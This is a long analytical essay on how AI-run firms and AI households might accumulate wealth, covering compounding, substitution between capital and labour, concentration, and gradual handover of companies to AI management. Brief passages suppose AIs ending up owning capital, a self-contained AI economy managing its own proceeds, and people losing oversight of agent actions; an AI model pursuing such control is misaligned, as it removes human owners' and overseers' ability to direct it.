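AI may also narrow the differences between investors' returns. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that once everyone has equally good AI advisers, everyone will earn the same return and shares of wealth will stay roughly fixed. If so, an AI household could increase its share only by saving more than people do. Trammell thinks the rich will probably keep earning somewhat higher returns, because some investments have fixed costs or are open only to large investors.

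### Saving for a share of AI labour

People might save more if they expected AI to take over their work, and this would shrink the advantage of a patient AI household. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models such a response. Households know that AI may one day replace all human labour, but not when. When it does, the labour income that used to go to workers goes to whoever controls the AI, and richer households control more of it. If k is a household's capital and K is the average, then

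household's AI labour ∝ (k/K)^λ

When λ is 0, every household gets the same amount. A household twice as rich as another gets twice as much when λ is 1 and four times as much when λ is 2.

Maresca takes the probabilities of AI's arrival from Cotra and the forecasting site Metaculus. With λ at 1, the one-year interest rate rises to 9.9% on Cotra's forecasts and 16.3% on Metaculus's, compared with about 3% when wealth doesn't affect who gets the AI labour. Households save about 80% of output at first. Without the competition for AI labour, they would run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years, because they expect to be much richer later.

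All this saving pushes down the return on ordinary capital, such as factories. But lenders demand a high interest rate, because they give up capital that could have secured them a larger share of AI labour. Increases in λ raise this rate by less when λ is already high. Under the Metaculus forecasts, raising λ from 0 to 1 adds 13 percentage points to the one-year rate, while raising it from 2 to 4 adds less than 1.

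In such an economy, an AI household that earned the average return and saved everything would hold a shrinking share of wealth until AI took over human labour. Wages are 64% of output in the model, and people consume only about 20% of output, so they save most of their wages as well as all the income from their capital. The gap in the earlier formula is therefore negative.

Real households save far less than 80% of output, and Maresca accepts that the figure is extreme. The model also gives every household the same initial wealth and the same beliefs, so their shares never change. It can show how strongly people might compete to save, but not whose share of wealth would grow.

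Maresca calls the result a form of prisoner's dilemma. Each household saves to get ahead of the others, but all save equally, so they give up consumption and none gains a larger share. One objection is that the savings aren't wasted, because they pay for the data centres and research that bring advanced AI sooner. The model excludes this by fixing the probabilities of AI's arrival and the total amount of labour. Maresca has replied that saving probably does affect both, and that the paper is meant to isolate the competition for shares.

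The objection weakens the claim that households would be better off if they all agreed to save less. Households would still compete to save, since one that saves less than its neighbours ends up with a smaller share. And if extra saving does bring AI sooner, an AI household will have fewer years to compound its wealth before parity.

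## What limits the return on reinvested profit

An AI household's wealth compounds at a steady rate only if each new dollar earns as much as the one before. A small business can keep this up for a while, but eventually it runs out of customers, attracts imitators or has to pay more for each extra sale. The return on capital across the whole economy is also limited, to a degree that depends on how much of the economy's work still needs people.

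### A niche fills up

Suppose an AI household sells builders the energy-code reports they need for permits, as one of the MMM-Bench businesses did, but at a profit. It starts with $10,000, earns 60% a year on the money in the business, and reinvests all the profit. After a little over six years, it has $200,000 in the business and serves nearly every builder who might want a report, so it puts its later profit into an index fund that earns 5%.

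| Household's wealth | Yearly profit from the business | Yearly return from the fund | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $120,000 | $0 | 60% |
| $2 million | $120,000 | $90,000 | 10.5% |
| $20 million | $120,000 | $990,000 | 5.6% |

A business that earns 60% a year on $200,000, but can't profitably use more capital, hardly matters to a household with $20 million. To earn 60% on $1 billion, the household would need 5,000 such businesses, and it would need another 3,000 the next year to reinvest the profit at the same rate. Copies of one AI might be able to run them all, but each business would need its own idea and customers.

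Success also attracts imitators, who can rent the same model, and competition cuts profits, as it did in Vending-Bench Arena. Even the inventors of a new technology rarely keep most of the gains. Trammell and Patel give the example of railways, which mainly enriched people who traded goods that trains could carry cheaply.

Rising costs can stop a business from growing while it still looks profitable. If a customer is worth $50 and the first thousand cost $10 each to find, the business makes $40,000. If the next thousand cost $50 each, they add no profit, although the average across all two thousand is still $20 per customer. An AI manager that looked only at the average would keep buying advertisements.

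Financial markets can absorb far more money, but they are also more competitive. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, collected daily stock recommendations from several language models. The models mostly chose companies getting a lot of media attention. Neither holding their picks nor trading on their advice earned significantly more than holding similar stocks.

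New firms can escape these limits for a time. Some grow very quickly, largely by taking customers from established firms, and an AI-run firm could do this even if the economy were not growing. Once its growth slowed, an owner who wanted to keep compounding at the same pace would have to find the next such firm before other investors did.

High returns become less plausible as the owner's share of the economy rises. A household that held 1% of the world's wealth and earned a 60% annual return would take in about $3.4 trillion a year. That is roughly 7% to 9% of the world's capital income, and competitors would have a strong incentive to compete for it.

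### Too much capital for too few workers

Economists describe the limit on capital as a whole with a production function, a formula for how much an economy can make from its capital, K, and its labour, L. A standard version is

Y = [aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here Y is output, a sets the importance of capital, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace labour. When σ is close to zero, a machine is nearly useless without a person to work it. When σ is infinite, machines can replace people at a fixed rate. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = K^a L^(1−a), which economists call Cobb-Douglas.

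In a competitive market, capital earns what the last unit of it adds to output:

r = a(Y/K)^(1/σ)

For example, suppose capital at first earns a third of all income and returns 10% a year before wear and tear. Then suppose the amount of capital grows tenfold while the number of workers and the technology stay the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output compared with before | Return on capital | Capital's share of income |
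|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 0.2% | 5% |
| 1 | 2.2 times | 2.2% | 33% |
| 2 | 3.0 times | 5.4% | 61% |
| Infinite | 4.0 times | 10% | 83% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the owners have ten times as much capital but only a fifth of their former income. No amount of capital could raise output by more than half. In practice, the owners would stop investing long before their capital grew tenfold, because a return of 0.2% wouldn't pay for replacing worn-out machines.

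Trammell and Patel compare such owners to the owners of wells in a desert. An owner who digs another well gets richer, but if they all keep digging, water becomes so cheap that they earn less in total.

With an elasticity of 1, the return still falls towards zero, but slowly enough that capital keeps its share of income. With an elasticity above 1, the return stays above a positive minimum, however much capital people accumulate. In this example, that minimum is 3.3% for an elasticity of 2.

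The evidence suggests that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour has not been above 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which finds that capital is not a close substitute for labour in the United States. They add that if capital alone could already sustain growth, each improvement in technology could have raised the growth rate permanently, but growth in the leading economies has been fairly steady for centuries.

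The recent fall in labour's share of US output does not necessarily contradict this. The share fell to 52.8% in the second quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947 (Fortune, 2026). Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains behind the fall mostly came before the AI boom. Labour's share can also fall when a few firms gain the power to charge more, even if machines are no better at replacing people.

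Scarce labour slows an AI household's growth indirectly. It keeps the ordinary return on capital low, so the household cannot grow quickly just by holding ordinary assets. It does not directly limit the share of wealth that one household can own. A household with $1 billion is too small to push down the world's return on capital, and it can also grow by buying shares from people who are spending their savings, which adds no capital to the world.

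### When machines can replace the workers

AI could remove this limit by providing labour that investors can accumulate like machinery. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) calls this "artificial labour".

In the extreme case, where machines and people are perfect substitutes, output is

Y = AK + BL

B is the productivity of labour. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. A shortage of workers no longer lowers the return on capital, which stays at A as capital accumulates. Reinvestment alone can then keep the economy growing exponentially, even if technology stops improving.

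Before AI reaches human level, it can do some essential tasks but not others. Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity of substitution below 1 between tasks, so total output stays finite even if output of some tasks is unlimited. This is a milder, economy-wide version of Kremer's O-ring argument. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes people moving to the tasks that AI can't do, where they are scarce and therefore well paid.

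But the bottleneck may leave a lot of room for growth. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that workers whose old tasks are automated can take up the remaining ones. If people must still do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This assumes that people can switch easily, which most former drivers couldn't do if the last task were surgery.

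Binder's example counts against the strongest version of the smallness claim, in which AI-run firms stay negligible until AI matches people in all work. The return on capital could rise well before then, once AI could do most tasks. The example counts less against the version in which these firms stay negligible until AI matches people at management, because the tasks left to people might include running firms.

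Accumulating capital can also bring automation forward. While machines still need workers, more capital makes each worker more productive and raises wages. Replacing workers then becomes profitable even if the replacement is expensive. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, robots are worth building once

K/L > (1/θ) × α/(1−α)

Here 1/θ is the cost of enough robots to do one worker's job, and α is the share of income that goes to ordinary equipment. If α is a third, robots are worth building once capital per worker reaches half that cost. The United States has about $34 trillion of productive capital, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, or roughly $210,000 per worker. By this rough test, it would be worth spending up to about $420,000 on robots that could do one worker's entire job. Humanoid robots already cost less than that, but they can't yet do most workers' entire jobs.

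Compounding and parity therefore affect each other. Reinvestment brings forward the date when replacing people becomes profitable, and replacing people raises the return on further reinvestment. A calculation that assumes a constant growth gap from today until parity could overestimate the gap in the early years and underestimate it in the last ones.

The highest returns may come soon after machines learn to do a job, while those machines are still scarce. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. Such a return would last only until there were enough robots to push down the price of their work. An AI household with savings to invest before then could grow enormously, while one that arrived a few years later would earn ordinary returns. This could also happen on a smaller scale whenever AI matches humans at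 a single valuable task.

### "Capital in the 22nd Century"

Trammell and Patel use the change in elasticity to argue that inequality will become extreme. They start from Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth concentrates indefinitely unless something interrupts it, which they think was wrong about the past but will be right about the future. Their argument goes as follows:

1. So far, capital has needed labour. When the rich accumulate more capital, returns fall and wages rise, which keeps inequality in check.
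2. Advanced AI and robotics will make capital a good substitute for labour. Capital's share of income will then approach 100%.
3. People own capital very unequally. On the Gini scale, where 0 means that everyone has the same amount and 1 means that one person has everything, the United States scores 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares.
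4. The rich save more and earn higher returns, so inequality will keep growing once falling returns no longer correct it.
5. The shocks that used to break up fortunes, such as wars and spendthrift heirs, may become rarer.

They conclude that nearly everything will eventually belong to those who are richest when machines take over the work, especially those who save the most and invest for the long run. They also conclude that only a steep, progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries, could prevent this.

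Most of the argument concerns the period after full automation. Before then, capital still needs labour, which supports the claim that AI-run firms and households will be small. After full automation, a poor AI household, much like a poor person, could no longer get ahead by working, because the price of AI labour would be close to the cost of running it. Trammell and Patel advise anyone who starts without a fortune to take unusually large risks, because they have no other hope of catching up, even though they will probably lose their money.

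The essay assumes that people will own the machines, including the AIs that found companies. One commenter predicts that the AIs will end up with the capital, because they will understand new kinds of assets much better than human investors do. The formulas above allow either outcome, since the return on a machine doesn't depend on who owns it.

The most important reply is that people may still want to buy things done by other people. If they spend a large enough share of their income on these, wages cannot fall to nothing as a share of income. Trammell and Korinek list childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and human oversight of AI as possible examples. In a follow-up for Forethought, *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell points out that labour's share falls towards zero in every standard model if automation goes far enough. The original essay's argument requires only that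 every job have a machine-made alternative that buyers consider a fairly good substitute. In childcare, that means parents would have to accept a robot nanny, and some might pay any price to avoid one.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, tries to separate questions that the debate tends to merge, including how easily machines replace workers and how fast equipment wears out. Depreciation is especially important for AI. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value each year, while the traditional rule of thumb for capital in general is 5% to 10%. A chip that earns 40% of its price in a year therefore adds only 10% of its price to its owner's wealth. Capital could take most of the economy's income, and its owners might still have to spend much of that income replacing equipment.

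ITIF, an American think tank, dismisses such models in *No, AI Will Not Skyrocket Income Inequality* (2026) and offers a simpler formula, in which output grows as fast as productivity. That formula gives the size of the economy but not who gets the income, which is what Trammell and Patel are arguing about. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi complains that people in these debates often leave key assumptions unstated or don't realise they are making them.

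Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, study an economy that gradually approaches the automation of every task. They derive a condition for "capital dominance", where all national income goes to the owners of capital. Even if every task is eventually automated, this outcome depends on the other forces that determine wages and returns. They favour a tax-funded basic income as a remedy.

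How well each owner manages capital would also affect who gains. Suppose two households have $1 million each, and one can earn 8% on capital while the other can earn 4%. If the worse manager lends everything to the better one at 6%, the better manager earns $160,000 on the combined $2 million and pays $60,000 in interest. Its own wealth grows by 10% a year, and the lender's by 6%. The better manager controls all the capital immediately but at first owns only half of it, and its share rises slowly. An AI that was better at investing than most people might therefore manage a great deal of human wealth long before it owned much.

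### Steel, robots and von Neumann

Growth on this scale would need buyers for the output, but not all of them have to be consumers. A firm can profit from selling to other firms, and machines also create demand, as they do in Korinek's model. In a popular version of the worry that there would be too few buyers, the research firm Citrini calls output that never reaches consumers "ghost GDP", because machines buy no discretionary goods (Fortune 2026).

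Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?* describes an extreme version of this idea. One company uses steel to make mining robots, and another uses mining robots to produce steel. They sell to each other and keep growing, though no person wants more of either product. Alexander imagines a whole economy of this kind, with AI-run banks lending to AI-run companies, that would show every sign of growth but serve no purpose.

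The mathematician John von Neumann modeled how fast such an economy could grow if all output went back into production and every good increased at the same rate. For example, suppose that steel and robots are the only goods, and that production uses up all its inputs within a year. Making a ton of steel takes 0.1 tons of steel and 0.02 robots. Making a robot takes 8 tons of steel and 0.1 robots. The economy starts the year with 2,000 tons of steel and 100 robots.

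| Activity | Steel used | Robots used | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making steel | 400 tons | 80 | 4,000 tons of steel |
| Making robots | 1,600 tons | 20 | 200 robots |
| Total used | 2,000 tons | 100 | |

Both stocks double, so the economy can repeat this the next year at twice the scale. No other mix of the two goods allows faster lasting growth. If the economy started with 2,000 tons of steel but only 50 robots and made the two goods in these proportions, half the steel would sit idle in the first year.

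The growth rate equals the rate of profit. If a robot sells for 20 tons of steel, then making one uses up inputs worth 10 tons, and making a ton of steel uses up inputs worth half a ton. Each company therefore doubles its money every year, and because it reinvests all of it, it also doubles in size.

People can consume some of the output without stopping the growth. Half of the 4,000 tons and 200 robots replaces what production used up. If people consume half of the rest, the stocks grow by 50% a year and double in about 20 months. If they consume all of the rest, the economy stays the same size.

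Alexander doubts that a loop like this would form except by accident. The first companies have to sell to people, later ones sell to those companies, and the shareholders at the end of every chain are human. A rich person could pay to set one up, but would have little reason to.

The steel company needs ore as well as robots to make steel, and if people own the mines, they can charge for access. In the two-good example, the mine owners could take up to 72% of all the steel before the loop stopped growing. They would then consume its output, so the loop would no longer be pointless, at least for them.

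The loop must also earn as high a return as other investments. If its companies earn 3% while lenders can get 6% elsewhere, lenders will withdraw their money and shareholders will want to sell the machines. This would close a low-return loop, but one that doubled its money every year would attract human investors as well. An AI household that owned the companies outright and had no debts could keep even a low-return loop going, because nobody could force it to sell. Its share of the world's wealth would shrink, though.

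Alexander suggests that people might deliberately create entities with preferences of their own, such as a charity that pays for mathematical research forever. Such an entity, like an AI household, would influence what the economy produces in proportion to its money. AI households with 0.1% of the world's purchasing power could support a few strange industries, but most production would still be for people. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* describes the opposite extreme, in which an increasingly self-contained AI economy booms while the human economy stagnates, and AIs manage the proceeds themselves.

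Binder applies von Neumann's method to the 2017 US input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. With robots and chips in place of workers and no other new technology, physical output could double roughly every year. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes, most of the remainder replaces worn-out equipment, and extra factories would have no workers to staff them.

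The calculation assumes full automation, so it doesn't show that AI-run firms could grow this fast now, but it weakens the idea that growth must stop once people have enough cars and shoes. In a discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, one reader asked who would be buying a car every other day. Another answered that rival countries or companies might put everything into an arms race, which has no natural limit.

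### Weak demand

A shortage of buyers could still reduce growth if the people with money neither spent it nor found anything worth investing in. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas imagines an island with 100 workers and 10 owners, who each want only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing, so total demand is 200 items a day, although the machines could produce 10,000.

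Imas then gives a numerical example. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive, and owners spend 20 cents. Before automation, labour gets 60% of income, so people on average spend 62 cents of each extra dollar. They also spend a basic 38 units whatever their income. Output must equal total spending:

Y = 38 + 0.62Y, so Y = 100

After automation, labour gets 5% of income and average spending out of each extra dollar falls to 23.5 cents. Cheaper goods raise basic spending only to 40 units, because people already have most of what they want. Output is now 40 ÷ 0.765, or about 52, which is little more than half its earlier level even though the economy can make more than before.

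This version leaves out investment. When Imas adds it, keeping output at 100 would require investing more than half of that output. Imas considers this unrealistic unless there are many more profitable investments than there are now. Without them, output falls to about 37.

Binder's economy would have such investments, because when machines can build more machines without needing scarce workers, owners who have all the fish they want can still profit from building power stations and robot factories. Imas's slump therefore seems most likely if automation removes people's wages before it can expand physical production cheaply, for example if AI takes over office work years before robots can build factories.

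AI households could raise or lower demand. A household that saved all its income as cash would make a slump worse, while one that spent its profit on new data centres would help prevent a slump.

Imas also discusses work by Seth Benzell and colleagues on a slower decline, in which automation cuts wages, people save less, and the capital stock shrinks over generations. AI households that reinvested their income would counteract this, but they would also come to own a larger share of the capital.

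Imas thinks AI probably won't shrink the economy, because automation is likely to be gradual, people keep finding new things to want, and governments would probably respond before output fell. Weak demand could still slow growth, which would lower the returns of AI-run firms that sell to ordinary consumers.

### Energy, land and chips

Even an economy that can manufacture its workers needs inputs it can't easily make more of. In Trammell and Korinek's model, the fixed factor is land, which stands for natural resources in general and receives a fixed share of income. They put the current share at less than 5%.

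A scarce factor that receives a small share of income does little to lower the return on capital. If machines did all the work and land received 5% of income, a tenfold increase in capital would reduce a 10% return only to 8.9%. If workers were the scarce factor and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor were 1, the same increase would reduce it to 2.2%. Land would still slow growth in the long run, because the economy would need better technology to keep growing. But each percentage point of technological improvement would support 20 points of growth, compared with 1.5 points when capital receives a third of income.

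This result depends on land's share staying at 5%. If natural resources are harder to replace in production than this assumes, they will become the bottleneck and their share of income will rise towards 100%, as in the low-elasticity case. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models another way for fixed assets to gain. When other goods become cheap, people have more left to spend on assets that nobody can reproduce, and the income from those assets further raises demand for them. AI households that wanted sites for solar farms would add to this demand.

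The world uses energy at less than a five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. If the world's energy use doubled every year, it would reach the limit set by that sunlight in little more than 12 years.

Shortages of raw materials would limit growth sooner. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* estimates that building enough capital for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the world's oil. The copper content of mined ore has already fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today. But mining is a small part of total output, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, so the paper predicts that shortages would slow growth rather than stop it. Without fossil fuels, an economy might take closer to two years than one to double.

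Power stations take a long time to build, which also limits how quickly growth could start. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* finds that after full automation, energy production would take about four years to double and roughly half as long to double again, even though machinery could double within months. The size of the initial investment matters less. In a simplified version of the model, investing 13% of GDP a year in a self-reproducing machine sector would double the economy in about five years, while investing only 0.1% would take about 12.

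Chips are the most important scarce input for AI-run firms before AI reaches human level. Their supply can grow, unlike that of land, but the factories that make the most advanced chips are hard to build and depend on specialised machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* finds that chips are too small a part of the economy's capital to hold back a fully automated economy for long. One reader objected that advanced chip production might be the main bottleneck, since doubling it every year with current technology could be difficult however much people spent.

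An AI-run firm could buy its own chips to avoid paying high rents in a shortage. But if chips lose 30% of their value in the first year, $100,000 worth of them would have to earn $30,000 that year, after paying for power, for the firm to break even.

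## Capital concentration and the transfer of large firms to AI management

An AI-run firm could start out very large if the owners of a very large company put an AI in charge. It wouldn't need to grow through compounding, and the third premise of the smallness claim, that AI-run entities start with almost nothing, would be false. Producing 1% of world GDP would take about 1.3 million of the example web shops, but fewer than a dozen companies the size of Google's parent, Alphabet. Alphabet's operating profit alone was more than $110 billion in 2025, and its value added also includes pay and depreciation.

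### Handing over a company by degrees

Owners would probably transfer large firms to AI management gradually. Suppose a retailer with $100 billion in yearly sales lets an AI set prices in one region, then in all of them. Next, the AI orders stock, chooses suppliers and drafts the budget. Managers approve every decision at first, and later only the unusual ones. Eventually the board gets one plan a year and always accepts it. The retailer is now an AI-run firm, though no single step made it one and its accounts look much as they did before. To notice the change, an outsider would have to know how often people altered the AI's proposals and whether they understood enough to object.

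Top executives' pay is a tiny part of a large firm's costs, so an AI that replaced them would have to be about as good at strategy as they are. An AI that replaced middle managers could be considerably worse than the people it replaced. Google's 30,000 middle managers, the number in Patel's essay, would cost $15 billion a year at an assumed $500,000 each, and saving that much would make up for many mediocre decisions. A large company might hand over most of its day-to-day management years before its strategy, and it would still count as human-run in the meantime.

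Handing existing large firms to AI management weakens the claim that AI-run firms and households will stay small until AI matches people in all work. Such a firm already has customers, and its staff can do what the AI can't. The less bold claim, that they will stay small until AI matches people in management, holds up better, since owners who want profit have little reason to give a large firm to a worse manager. Some might do it anyway, because they overestimate the AI or because rivals that let AI make decisions are reacting faster than they can.

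### How much AI does inside AI companies

The companies that build AI have probably gone furthest in giving it their own work. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code in September 2026, and output per engineer was 45 times its 2024 level, according to TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) ("Claude already writes 90% of Anthropic's code, with 45 times the productivity"). Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August, up from about 1% early in the year, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research, but none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

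AI wrote 25% of new code at Google in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. People still review this code. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concluded that AI had not significantly accelerated AI research and development as a whole. Decrypt reported that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute. Both this figure and the 75% figure can be true because an AI can write every line of a change that a person planned and corrected.

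Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, seemed to give a different picture in November. In an interview described in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. A measured finding deserves more weight than an interview remark, but the lab may have changed its methods since taking the measurements.

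### Why writing code is not running the firm

Someone still has to decide what the code is for. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to pursue. In one project, Claude-powered agents studied whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score the answers.

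Ordinary use shows the same division of labour. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 coding sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude most of those about how to do it.

OpenAI's researchers delegate on a similar scale. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, but this is limited evidence that people make the main decisions, because important decisions can be very short. A chief executive's orders are also a minimal share of the words a company produces. OpenAI provides better evidence by stating that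 people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system.

A huge increase in code also speeds up Anthropic's research by a smaller factor. In August, the company judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Suppose coding once took half the researchers' time and is now 45 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. Research would then be just under twice as fast, and further progress in coding would hardly speed it up.

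Claude's judgement is improving. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which knew how each session ended, judged whether the model's answer was better than the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 did better 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 64% of the time. Because the researchers had chosen badly in every case, a score of 50% is well short of matching their judgement in general.

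People may also lose control of the details without deciding to give it up. Reuters reports that about 30,000 agents at a time were working on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. The company screened every action before an agent carried it out, making more than a billion checks that month and blocking about one action in 47,000. At ten seconds per action, human review would take more than 17,000 full-time reviewers, so most of the checking has to be automatic. Anthropic expects human review of code to become the bottleneck if AI writes it faster than people can read it. A company could then slow down or have people review less of the code.

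Control over resources would be a better sign of AI management than any share of code written by AI. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop Gemini. How much this matters depends on whether the agents choose between research projects or only schedule jobs that people have already approved. Choosing between projects would be real management, because computing power is among an AI company's scarcest resources.

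None of these companies is an AI-run firm yet, and AI might instead make human-run firms much larger. Anthropic suggests that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of one with 1,000, because each employee directs a hierarchy of agents. If those 100 people still make the decisions, that output counts as the output of a human-run firm.

### Funds and boards

An investment fund should be easier to hand over to an AI than a retailer, because its manager mostly has to choose what to buy and sell. Investors have already put trillions of dollars into index funds, which follow a simple rule. In the United States, these overtook funds with human stock-pickers around the end of 2023, because they charged low fees and most stock-pickers couldn't beat them.

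AI managers now compete with index funds as well as with people, and so far they have shown little advantage. The AI Powered Equity ETF, which opened in 2017 and used IBM's Watson system to choose shares, trailed the S&P 500 over its first several years. In a study by Carlin and colleagues, the stocks that language models picked did no better than similar stocks. Many hedge funds let software decide individual trades, but people generally choose the strategies, limit the risks and switch off a program that loses too much.

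A few boards have publicized the appointment of an AI. In 2014, Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced that an algorithm called VITAL would have a say in its investments. International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, made an AI a non-voting observer on its board in 2024. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund announced in 2025 that an AI would have a vote on its board. People remain in charge when an AI has one vote among many, and such appointments bring publicity whether or not anyone listens to the AI.

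Informal delegation could matter more than formal delegation. A director who asks a chatbot how to vote, or an executive who signs whatever an AI drafts, hands over real power without telling anyone. There seem to be no systematic figures on how common this is.

### Training once and running many copies

Handing large firms over to AI management makes AI-run firms a large part of the economy only if capital is highly concentrated. Wealth is already concentrated, and AI might concentrate it further, because a developer can train a model once and run as many copies as its chips allow. Epoch AI argues that this gives AI increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling computing power can more than double output.

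The argument uses two assumptions. T is the computing power used to train a model, and I is the computing power used to run it (inference).

1. With the same model, twice as much inference produces twice as much output, because the developer can run twice as many copies.
2. A developer can use less training and make up for it with more inference. If training falls by a factor of x, output stays the same when inference rises by a factor of x^c.

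Together they imply that

output ∝ I × T^c

Epoch AI estimates that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. Its worked example compares four models. The table gives computing power in units of 10^26 arithmetic operations and sets model A's output to 1.

| Model | Training | Inference | Total computing | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
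| D | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Model B is model A with twice as many copies. Model C uses the extra computing for training instead, which makes each unit of inference twice as productive. Model D does both, so it produces four times as much as A with twice the computing. Two companies that each ran model A would together produce half as much as one company that pooled their chips and ran model D. If c were 0.5, doubling all the computing would raise output 2.8-fold instead of fourfold.

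These returns can't continue forever. Epoch AI notes that developers can trade training for inference only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude. Any product also needs a minimum amount of computing, so more training eventually stops helping.

The example also holds prices constant, but a firm that sells four times as much will usually have to charge less. If it must halve its price, its revenue only doubles, in proportion to its computing power, and the increasing returns disappear in money terms. They remain only if demand responds to price more strongly than this.

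Increasing returns in model training favour having few model builders, but they don't obviously favour having few firms that use the models. The owner of a small shop can rent a model that cost billions to train for a tiny part of that cost, or use an open-weight model without paying for its training. This would change if a builder kept its best model for itself and used it to enter other businesses. AI companies already use some models internally before releasing them. A lead of a few weeks is probably too short to take over an industry, but a builder that stopped selling access could have a lasting advantage in every market it entered.

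### What the largest companies spend

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on data centres, equipment and other capital in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. By October, their plans for 2026 totalled as much as $740 billion, or about $2 billion a day, based on figures in *Fortune*. At this rate, the four companies would spend Suleyman's $100,000 in just over four seconds, and an AI household with $1 billion could match their spending for half a day.

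Even these companies are running short of cash. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that capital spending by the same four and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the end of the year. Most had turned to outside finance or were considering it. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) ("90% of Claude's code is now written by Claude"), which covers Anthropic's stock market filing, describes the company's infrastructure commitments as colossal and counts them among the risks to its stability. Lenders who have put up that much money may object to an AI making the company's decisions.

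A newcomer can't match this spending, so it can't train a model of the same quality and has to rent or download one. In a chip shortage, it would also be supplied last, because the largest buyers have already signed contracts for years ahead. But it doesn't bear the large companies' risks. If they have built too much, computing prices will fall, and small AI-run firms will be among those that benefit.

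People decide on this spending, so it doesn't make these companies AI-run. The handover route depends on how few people would have to agree to let an AI make the decisions instead. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control a majority at Alphabet. Those two companies account for up to $350 billion of the planned spending, nearly half the total. In most other large companies, an AI's supporters would have to persuade a board and thousands of shareholders.

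### Would one conglomerate absorb the rest?

Some people expect ownership of capital to become almost completely concentrated once powerful AI is widely available. In this scenario, everyone with money tells an AI to earn the highest possible return. A few firms get ahead because they had more capital, earlier access or better luck. They move into markets such as advanced chip-making, where newcomers would need vast capital and years of experience, and keep prices just low enough to deter them. An AI can assign a copy of itself to run each new business, so the firm whose capital grows fastest keeps entering the next most profitable market and buying or outspending the existing firms, until it owns nearly everything of value.

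One firm could come to hold half of the world's wealth only if it kept growing faster than the others. That is unlikely if equally good AI evens out firms' returns, as it might for investors. By the formula for the growth gap, a conglomerate with 1% of the world's wealth would take 92 years to reach half if its wealth grew 5 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, or 15 years if it grew 30 points faster. A 30-point gap would be very hard to sustain once the firm held a tenth of the world's wealth, for the same reasons that a niche fills up.

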